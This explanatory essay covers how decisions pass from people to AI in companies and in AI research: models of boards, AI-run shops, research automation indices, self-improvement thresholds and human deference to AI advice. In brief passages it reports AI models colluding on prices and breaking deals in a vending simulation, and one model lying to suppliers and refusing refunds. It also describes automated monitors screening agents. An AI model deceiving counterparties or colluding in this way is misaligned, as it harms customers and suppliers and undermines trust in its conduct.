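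Skyfall, an AI start-up, may soon run a more informative trial. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported in July that Skyfall planned to buy a company and give an AI real authority over it, with the goal of doubling its revenue. SoylentNews' *Startup Plans to Buy a Company and Run It* gives a maximum price of $1 million and a deadline of six months. The AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and Skyfall has promised to publish both its failures and its successes.

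Revenue is a weak test, however, because a company can double its sales by spending more on advertising than the new customers are worth. Skyfall's founders also say they eventually want AI to take over routine work so people can concentrate on strategy, trust and accountability, which are central parts of a chief executive's job.

### What an executive with AI tells the board

Most companies that use AI in top management will probably start by having it advise a human chief executive. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, use a mathematical model to work out how this would change her relationship with the board. A board both advises the chief executive and decides whether to keep her, and these roles conflict because asking for help reveals that she needs it.

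In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. Nobody can observe how difficult the deal is or how able she is, but she checks her assessment and learns privately whether it is right. If it is wrong, she has time to consult either the board or an AI system, but not both.

The directors can assess any deal, but helping the chief executive distracts them from other duties and sometimes destroys the deal's value. They find out about the deal only if she asks for help. They can't see whether she has used AI, and the company can't stop her from using it. Once she asks for help, they conclude that she is less able than an average replacement, so an independent board will dismiss her.

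Before AI, she asks for help only if this condition holds:

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ B

Here w is her bonus if the deal succeeds, and B is the value she places on keeping her job. The board's independence, π, is the probability that it will be willing to fire her, and η is the probability that its distraction ruins the deal. The left side is her expected payoff if she asks, and the right side is her payoff if she keeps quiet, which is her job without the bonus.

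An AI adviser makes silence more attractive, because it may solve the problem without the board knowing. If it succeeds with probability κ, the condition becomes:

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B

Ferreira and Li illustrate the model with η = 0.4, κ = 0.2, B = 0.048 and a personal cost to the executive of 0.02 for finding a deal. With these values and no AI, the best bonus for shareholders to offer is 0.04, and the chance that the board is willing to fire her can be at most 50%. If the company kept the same bonus and board after she gained access to AI, she would stop asking the board for help. The firm would then rely on the AI's advice, which succeeds 20% of the time, instead of the board's help, which succeeds 60% of the time.

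To get her to talk again, shareholders have to appoint a friendlier board. At the same bonus, the highest workable chance of dismissal falls from 50% to 33%. A safer job also lets shareholders pay her less, but a smaller bonus gives her less reason to seek good advice, so the board has to become friendlier still. The model's solution is a bonus of about 0.033 and a 28% chance that the board is willing to fire her. Ferreira and Li's numbers are illustrative, not estimated from real companies.

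AI can still raise the firm's value in this model. It does so when it makes the executive better at assessing deals, even though the board again becomes friendlier, but it lowers the firm's value when it replaces the board's advice. Directors can also use AI to advise and monitor, which offsets some of the damage. This reverses the overall effect only if AI improves the directors' abilities considerably more than the executive's. If it helps both about equally, the board still monitors less.

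The model assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI. Without that assumption, an executive who needs help has no reason to consult the board. Many chief executives may already think that AI's advice is close to matching their board's. The INSEAD article cites a poll in which 94% of 500 chief executives believed that AI could offer better counsel than at least one of their board members, although AI would only have to outperform the weakest director for that to be true.

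The model also assumes that the chief executive always finds out when her own assessment is wrong, which may be too generous to executives. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people with access to an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know", were right less often and felt more confident. An executive affected like this might fail to consult the board because she hadn't noticed a problem.

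The model offers little evidence about an AI chief executive, because it assumes that only people can do the job's tasks. But it suggests that directors can lose some control over a company while a human still runs it, either because they hear less from the chief executive or because they hear as much as before but are less willing to act on it.

### Is there a fixed standard to reach?

All this assumes that an AI system can be good or bad at running a company. If Narayanan's objection to Cotra is right and success depends on having an edge over rivals, no test score could show that AI could do the job.

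A given level of profit is a poor standard because profit depends on how rivals behave. The $63,000 estimate for Vending-Bench 2 is for a business whose rivals do not respond to what it does. Andon Labs has also run versions in which AI models compete. In one, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a price floor, then undercut it before long. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended the year with the most money, $11,182.

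But a board can decide who should run the company without a fixed standard, as long as it knows whether the company would do better under an AI than under a person, given what its rivals are doing. Suppose two competing shops each make $100,000 a year under human managers. If both switch to the same AI, they may still make $100,000 each, as Narayanan's argument implies. But if only one switches and its rival's profit falls to $60,000, the rival's owners have a strong reason to switch too. Both human managers would then have lost their jobs, even though AI had given neither shop a lasting advantage.

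Rivals don't all have the same AI either. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in a competitive version of the test, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). GPT-5.5 reportedly won with honest tactics, while its opponent lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicised the result, which makes his company's product look good. Even so, it suggests that a company's choice of AI can affect whether it beats its rivals, at least until they all use equally good systems.

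Parts of the job also have a minimum standard that does not depend on how rivals perform. A manager who forgets the attendance policy or orders eggs for a café without a stove is doing badly even if competitors do no better. Current systems still fall short of this standard, so the relative-advantage objection is not yet the main obstacle to AI chief executives.

It will matter more once the systems stop making such mistakes. If the human part of the job keeps shifting, as Narayanan expects, a person working with AI might continue to beat AI alone. Entering both in the same competitive market, along with a person who has no AI, would test this. The contests between AI models include no people, so they can't settle the question.

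### What changed in Altman's view

In October 2025, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, Altman replied, "No, the whole thing." He said that an AI would clearly someday be able to run OpenAI much better than he could, and he expected AI to be good at most of the actual decisions "pretty soon" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). He was still willing to step aside in February 2026, when he told Forbes that he "would never stand in the way" (Agarwal, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, 2026).

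In July, Altman said on another podcast that the world wants to know about the person responsible for a company's decisions, and that people "don't really want an AI CEO". The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* called this the opposite of his earlier view.

Altman's July position was less of a reversal than it may seem, because he had already predicted public reluctance in October. He told Cowen then that people trust other people far more than AI, "even if that's irrational", and that society might take much longer to become comfortable with an AI in charge. At that time he treated the reluctance as a delay, and he wanted to find out what stood in the way of an AI chief executive and speed things up. In July he described it as a preference he shared, saying that he would much rather deal with a person than an AI for almost everything.

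He also became more doubtful about capability. In July he said that people are very good at a kind of judgement that AIs "seem to really deeply struggle with". That view fits the evidence from Andon Market better than his October remarks do. He did not say that AI would never acquire such judgement, so his longer-term forecast may not have changed.

In August Altman told the interviewer David Senra that he had underestimated inertia in people and in the economy. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he had expected GPT-4 to reshape the software industry soon after its release in 2023. He said he still copies and pastes and keeps to-do lists as he has for 20 years, although he has OpenAI's agent, Codex, to help. This differs from his point in July, because people who are slow to change their habits may not object to an AI boss.

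The Next Web points out that Altman benefits from calling people irreplaceable while his products are being blamed for job cuts. His July statement is also consistent with much of what he wanted in October, when he told Cowen that he might stay on as OpenAI's public face while an AI worked out what to do. A person would then still answer for the company's decisions, even if an AI made them.

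## Scientists and automated research loops

Scientists, like chief executives, make decisions and answer for them. Most of these decisions are part of a research loop in which scientists choose a question, design and run experiments, judge the results and choose the next question. Someone also has to take public responsibility for the published claims. AI systems now do much of the work in this loop, especially running experiments. People still choose most of the questions and decide which results to believe, which are also the tasks current systems do worst.

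### Who decides at each stage

People usually choose the research question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's use of programming agents into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The agents' work grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of what they wrote. That share is only a rough guide to authority, because an agent could cancel a project in a few words. But OpenAI also states that people set the research goals, choose which findings to pursue, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

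In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI handles the rest of the loop by giving agents the central questions from two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The researchers who wrote those papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches.

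For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models and a separate budget for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original authors then graded the paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

The agents started well but designed their studies badly. Their hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but they tested them on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and they settled on an approach too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but committed to an approach after five.

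The agents carried out the experiments much better. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. During the runs, the researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

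The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tabular data, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and did not recommend acceptance in any round. That reviewer raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they needed a different approach.

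The two agents were no better at choosing what to investigate next. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, although each finished with more than half of its AI credit unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, had already argued that AI will take over work slowly. But a second trial of one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same failures. The result was also uncertain beforehand, since the collaborators had given a median 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

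A larger doubt is that much of AI progress may come from improving a clear score, such as the time needed to train a small model, rather than from open-ended research. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks with such scores, so an agent that failed both trials could still be extremely useful to an AI company.

Some evidence also suggests that AI is getting better at choosing the next step in research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic of Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. This gain is substantial, but picking a good next step is easier than recognising, two days into a project, that the whole approach has failed.

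### Credit and responsibility for discoveries

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues describe how AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, produced three manuscripts for a conference workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the researchers withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at a major conference on language research, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

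Getting a paper accepted is weak evidence that an AI can do good research. When the AI conference NeurIPS tested its review process with two separate committees, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes.

Mathematics offers a more reliable test because a computer can check some proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. This check gives strong assurance that the formal statement is true, but mathematicians still have to confirm that it matches the paper's claim and judge whether the result is new or interesting. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

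Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, and even who made a discovery can be hard to establish. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) then reported that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people had chosen the question and done a good deal of the work before Claude contributed. Anthropic's claim that Claude "helped" could still be true, but the discovery would be much weaker evidence that AI can run the research loop.

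Journals generally do not accept AI as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The committee holds human authors responsible for any material that AI helped produce and expects them to disclose how they used AI.

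This rule requires people to take responsibility for the research but not to make the decisions in it. A scientist could let an AI choose the question, design the study and interpret the results, then check the paper, disclose what the AI did and sign it. Her signature is a real check if she understands the work well enough to reject it. If she signs several such papers a week, she probably doesn't, and her authority over the research is then only formal.

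### How much of AI research is automated

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, the most explicit published measure of how much AI contributes to AI development. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does the work with no human in the loop.

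Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AI at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it by itself.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. Anthropic reported no AL5 work in any area it measured.

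The word "leads" suggests more authority than Anthropic's definition gives. Suppose a professor asks a research assistant to find out whether a new training method works, and the assistant returns a week later with finished experiments. The assistant would have led the work by that definition, but the professor still chose the question and can reject the answer. The index shows that Claude is working for longer between human decisions, but not that it decides what Anthropic should research.

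Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model might give Claude too much credit, or miss a conversation in which people made the important decisions. If Anthropic used the same method throughout, a constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the steep rise since February. But staff may have changed how they record their work as they came to rely on agents, which could exaggerate the rise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company recognises both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

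The same release shows how little of AI agents' work people review. About 30,000 agents were working at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. AI therefore does most of the supervising as well as much of the research, and people see only the cases that automated systems rank as most urgent.

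OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was then using about three agent-workdays for each human workday.

OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents, like interns, need supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks. OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify outcomes and counted only tasks whose outcome that agent could determine, which probably favours programming over questions such as whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

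The companies' figures are reasonably consistent with the trials by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents can do several hours or even days of work when a person has defined the task, but they do much worse when they have to decide what counts as a good answer. Usage is a poor measure of progress, however, because an engineer who runs ten times as many experiments may learn little if she chooses them badly or has to wait for computing power.

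METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure progress itself, and estimated a roughly twofold acceleration, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast forward. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. Outsiders therefore have an independent estimate, which is much better than a company's word, but they can't fully check how METR reached it. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

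### A company that authorises its own researcher

AI research differs from other roles that people might hand over to AI, such as running a shop, because an AI that does it well helps to build a better AI, which can then do more research. When a company lets AI do more of this research, it also speeds up the arrival of AI that could do other jobs, including running a company. One laboratory's decision about what to authorise can therefore change what AI is capable of everywhere.

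An AI company is also both the supplier and the user of its automated researcher. It builds the system, tests it, decides how much freedom to give it and benefits from the results. No customer or regulator has to agree before the company uses the system internally, unless a law or contract requires it. A board that wanted an AI chief executive, by contrast, would probably buy one from a supplier and have every reason to doubt the supplier's claims.

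In May 2026 METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automated all of it.

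People inside the companies can be uneasy about the arrangement too. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its evidence of faster research at the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules. OpenAI says it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement and doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, but it is still trying to build an automated researcher.

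### What would make the loop self-sustaining

How much this matters depends on how strongly AI's contributions to research speed up further AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues set out the conditions for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stay fixed. Even complete automation of research would not guarantee this, because each discovery might make the next one much harder to find.

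Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, developers needed about 700 times less in 2026 than in 2019 to match GPT-2, an early language model. Greater efficiency affects the rate of further discovery in two ways. It makes new improvements directly easier or harder to find, and it makes AI more capable, so that AI can contribute more to the search. Progress accelerates by itself if:

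a + (b × c) > 1

Raising algorithmic efficiency by 1% directly changes the rate of discovery by *a*%. It also increases AI capability by *c*%, and each 1% increase in capability raises the rate of discovery by *b*%.

The threshold is 1 because growth stays steady only if the pace of improvement rises in proportion to the efficiency already reached. Suppose algorithms become 10% more efficient. If researchers and AI then find improvements only 6% faster, each month's gain is a smaller share of the total, and growth slows. If they find improvements 12% faster, growth speeds up. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, the value of *a* alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress has required more and more researchers.

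Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, to estimate how capable AI is. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including both people and computing power, have each been tripling every year. On these assumptions, each threefold gain in efficiency has needed about three times as much effort as the last.

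If outside inputs stopped growing, better AI would have to supply the extra research effort. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Those seven points would have to triple research effort to keep the pace steady, and more than triple it to increase the pace. They put the threshold at about 15% more research effort per point.

They estimate that the recent gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that fourfold gain, compounded, over the 16 points. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort, which is less than the tripling required for the loop.

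Even 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making people four times as productive does not make the whole research effort four times as large. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

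The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite researcher Anson Ho's 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. Using Ho's figure in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. Research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the calculation is only weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun.

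An acceleration might also begin and then stop. If AI could do everything in research except recognise a promising idea, the supply of people with good judgement would limit progress. A shortage of computing power or high-quality data could do the same. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training more than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no computing power, training would still need half as much as before.

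Progress could also be limited to narrow abilities. AI might rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can score each attempt, without getting much better at tasks with slow or ambiguous results. Luna struggled with a task of this second kind, running a shop in San Francisco. A company could then have an excellent automated engineer but no AI fit to be its chief executive, although a breakthrough in how AI learns could extend the gains to other work.

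*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, another analysis from September 2026, uses a similar model to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and it can also progress quickly without being self-amplifying. If companies learn from one another's improvements, the industry can become self-amplifying even when no single company is. This matters for oversight because a company that measured only its own feedback could honestly report that it was below the threshold for self-amplification while contributing to an acceleration across the industry.

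Neither result means that people will leave the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" when AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost, but they note that people might still do the work because of regulation or slow adoption. They list the decision to automate as something for future models to explain. Their current formula describes how strong the feedback would be under given conditions, but it doesn't predict whether companies will choose to create them.

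### Keeping people in the loop by design

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that companies should build AI that needs human partners. They think AI that improves itself without people would be dangerous and might be slow to achieve. They propose "co-improvement" instead, which means training AI specifically to do research with people, from the first ideas through to the experiments. People would become better researchers as the AI improved, and would still help decide the direction of the research.

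Weston and Foerster argue that this would be faster and safer than pursuing full autonomy. The claim about speed is plausible for now. The agents in the trials by Kirgis and colleagues wasted days on weak approaches, and an experienced researcher who checked on them the first evening could have redirected them. People also intervened frequently in OpenAI's longer tasks, which suggests that they still add a great deal.

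The proposal also shows that developers have some choice over which capabilities arrive first. If companies train and test agents mainly on tasks the agents finish alone, they will probably get agents that are good at working alone. Testing how much a person and an agent achieve together would reward different skills, such as explaining a result clearly or asking for help at the right moment.

Speed will become a weaker argument for keeping people in the research if AI acquires the judgement it now lacks. People would then slow the research down, and a company would need other reasons to keep them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened with one part of the work at Anthropic, where human review has become the constraint as Claude produces more code. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that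 speeding up one part of a process leaves the slower parts to limit the whole.

How much people slow down research depends on which parts of the loop they keep. A hypothetical project takes researchers 1,000 hours: 10 to choose the question and decide what to make of the answer, 190 to review the work, and 800 to do everything else. If AI does those 800 hours of work 100 times faster, the project takes 208 hours, which is nearly five times as fast. If AI also does the reviewing 100 times faster, the project takes about 20 hours, which is 50 times as fast, and people still spend 10 of those hours making the most important decisions.

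This gives companies a strong incentive to automate review and much less incentive to give up choosing the questions. It also makes one of Anthropic's scenarios seem more stable than it otherwise might. In that scenario, as The Decoder describes it, AI continues to make research more efficient but people control the direction of research, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on this path. It also describes a future in which progress stalls, which it considers unlikely, and one in which AI improves itself without people.

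Slow human review is useful to anyone who worries about self-sustaining acceleration. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a shortage of human labour weakens the effect of better AI on research, whether AI needs the humans or a company insists on them. Human review could therefore keep the feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and leave more time to develop safeguards. The delay would be intentional, but a company would bear much of the burden while everyone else shared the benefit.

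It is also unclear whether people can keep control of the direction of research after they stop reviewing the work. A research director with 100,000 agents would have to choose the next question from the agents' own summaries. The agents in the trials by Kirgis and colleagues showed no significant sign of hiding or misrepresenting their results, but one of them still declared an approach hopeless after a few weak tests. A director who read only that conclusion might have ended the whole line of research, with no way of knowing that her decision was a mistake.

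## How decisions pass to AI while people keep the title

A research director who depends on her AI agents' summaries has the same problem as any boss whose staff know more than she does. Aghion and Tirole modeled this problem mathematically. Their model, applied to an AI agent, shows how a person can lose control of decisions while keeping the full right to make them.

### A model of checking and deferring

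A human has to choose one of several projects, or none, and an AI agent examines them and recommends one. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would turn out very badly, so someone who knows nothing about them would rather choose none than pick at random.

The human can learn enough to judge for herself, but this takes time. She succeeds with probability E, which rises with her effort. The AI learns enough to make a recommendation with probability e. If the human's favourite project goes ahead, she gets her best payoff, B. If the AI's favourite goes ahead, she gets only αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.6, for example, the AI's favourite gives her 60% of her best payoff on average.

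The human has formal authority throughout. When she knows enough, she picks her favourite, whatever the AI recommends. When she doesn't but the AI does, she approves its recommendation, because that beats doing nothing and she has no basis for choosing anything else. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. When neither knows enough, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of checking

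Aghion and Tirole don't commit to a particular cost. A simple choice is cE²/2, which makes each extra bit of certainty more expensive than the last. If she checks a little more, she gains B in some cases where deferring would have brought her αeB on average. She should keep going until that gain equals the extra cost, cE, which gives:

E = (1 − αe)B/c

So she checks more when the stakes are high, and less when checking is expensive or the AI is good. The AI has real authority whenever it knows enough and she does not, which happens with probability:

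(1 − E)e

Suppose B and c are both 1. With a mediocre AI, where e is 0.5 and α is 0.6, E is 0.70. The human decides 70% of cases, the AI decides 15%, and nobody knows enough to decide the rest. If the AI improves until e and α are both 0.95, E falls to about 0.10 and the AI decides about 86% of cases. The human still has the same formal authority and could overrule the AI every time.

She is also better off, because her payoff after subtracting the effort of checking rises from about 0.55 to 0.91. She defers because it is sensible, so telling her to be more careful would only waste her time.

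This version holds e fixed for simplicity. In the original, the subordinate chooses how hard to work, and he works harder when his boss interferes less because he is more likely to get his way. That gives the boss a reason to interfere less, and Aghion and Tirole show that she may even want to be overloaded so that her staff know she won't interfere. Overruling software doesn't reduce its effort, so this reason mostly disappears with AI.

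Other parts of the theory may not apply to AI either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that economists and courts developed their ideas about agents with humans in mind. For example, Aghion and Tirole show that a large enough bonus can persuade a subordinate to recommend what his boss wants, but a company can't pay software a bonus.

The least realistic assumption is that the human knows how good the AI is. Suppose she believes e and α are both 0.95, but α is really 0.6. She will check so little that the AI decides 86% of cases. If she knew the true value, she would leave it only 54%. Her payoff is about 0.61 instead of the 0.91 she expects, and because she rarely checks, she may not find out for a long time.

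### How well people judge when to defer

Experiments suggest that people often misjudge when to trust an AI, sometimes relying on it too much and sometimes too little. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

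On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better.

Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

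The hotel result shows a problem for human authority that Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out. In the model, a human who checks a decision never makes it worse and loses only time. In the experiment, people's interventions reduced accuracy, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have done better to take away their final say. However, the researchers could score each answer because every review was either fake or genuine. A company often can't tell whether its chief executive or its AI has the better strategy, even years later.

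Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the results included how the AI performed alone, so the second figure is less certain. AI agents also found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

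These averages can't separate people who trusted the AI too much from people who trusted it too little. Researchers call the first error automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, as the model predicts for a higher c. People with a favourable view of AI were also less likely to correct wrong suggestions, which is closer to misjudged trust.

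Paying people for accuracy only partly restores their willingness to say "I don't know" when they have AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where the advice was usually wrong, participants paid for accuracy asked the AI less often, got more answers right and admitted ignorance somewhat more, but still far less than people without AI. The payments were small, so a manager with her job at stake might be more careful.

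Other studies find that people resist AI more than they obey it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The rate of accepting wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not test whether people miss a problem that the AI fails to mention.

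Medical experts were also fairly resistant to AI advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Of those changes, 38 were wrong, or about 7% of all the assessments.

But these experts had to make their own estimate before they saw the AI's. In the model's terms, the researchers had already made them put in the effort of checking. A busy manager can skip that step, so the experiment probably understates how much people defer to AI at work.

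### More work than people can check

An AI can also gain real authority without becoming any better, by producing more. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. These are proposed changes to the company's code that a colleague would normally review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

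The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The typical pull request was also longer. People kept up partly by reviewing less, while automated reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
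| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to read the code, since good code may need no comment. But it is hard to see why the number of changes that deserved comment would stay the same as reviewers received more of them.

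Aghion and Tirole's model of an overloaded boss predicts something very similar. Suppose the human with the mediocre AI has to make twice as many decisions, and the burden on her depends on her total checking. With the same numbers as before, her best choice is to do the same total checking, spread over twice as many cases. E falls from 0.70 to 0.35, and the share of cases the AI decides rises from 15% to about 33%.

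He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost human reviews had not been catching much. But these measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so results may differ at other companies.

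Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, describes fatigue that can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers said that AI-written submissions had given them more to review. Some companies no longer try to keep up. According to *Level Up!*, StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents forbid people to review code at all. StrongDM has authorised this openly, so it is at least clear who decides.

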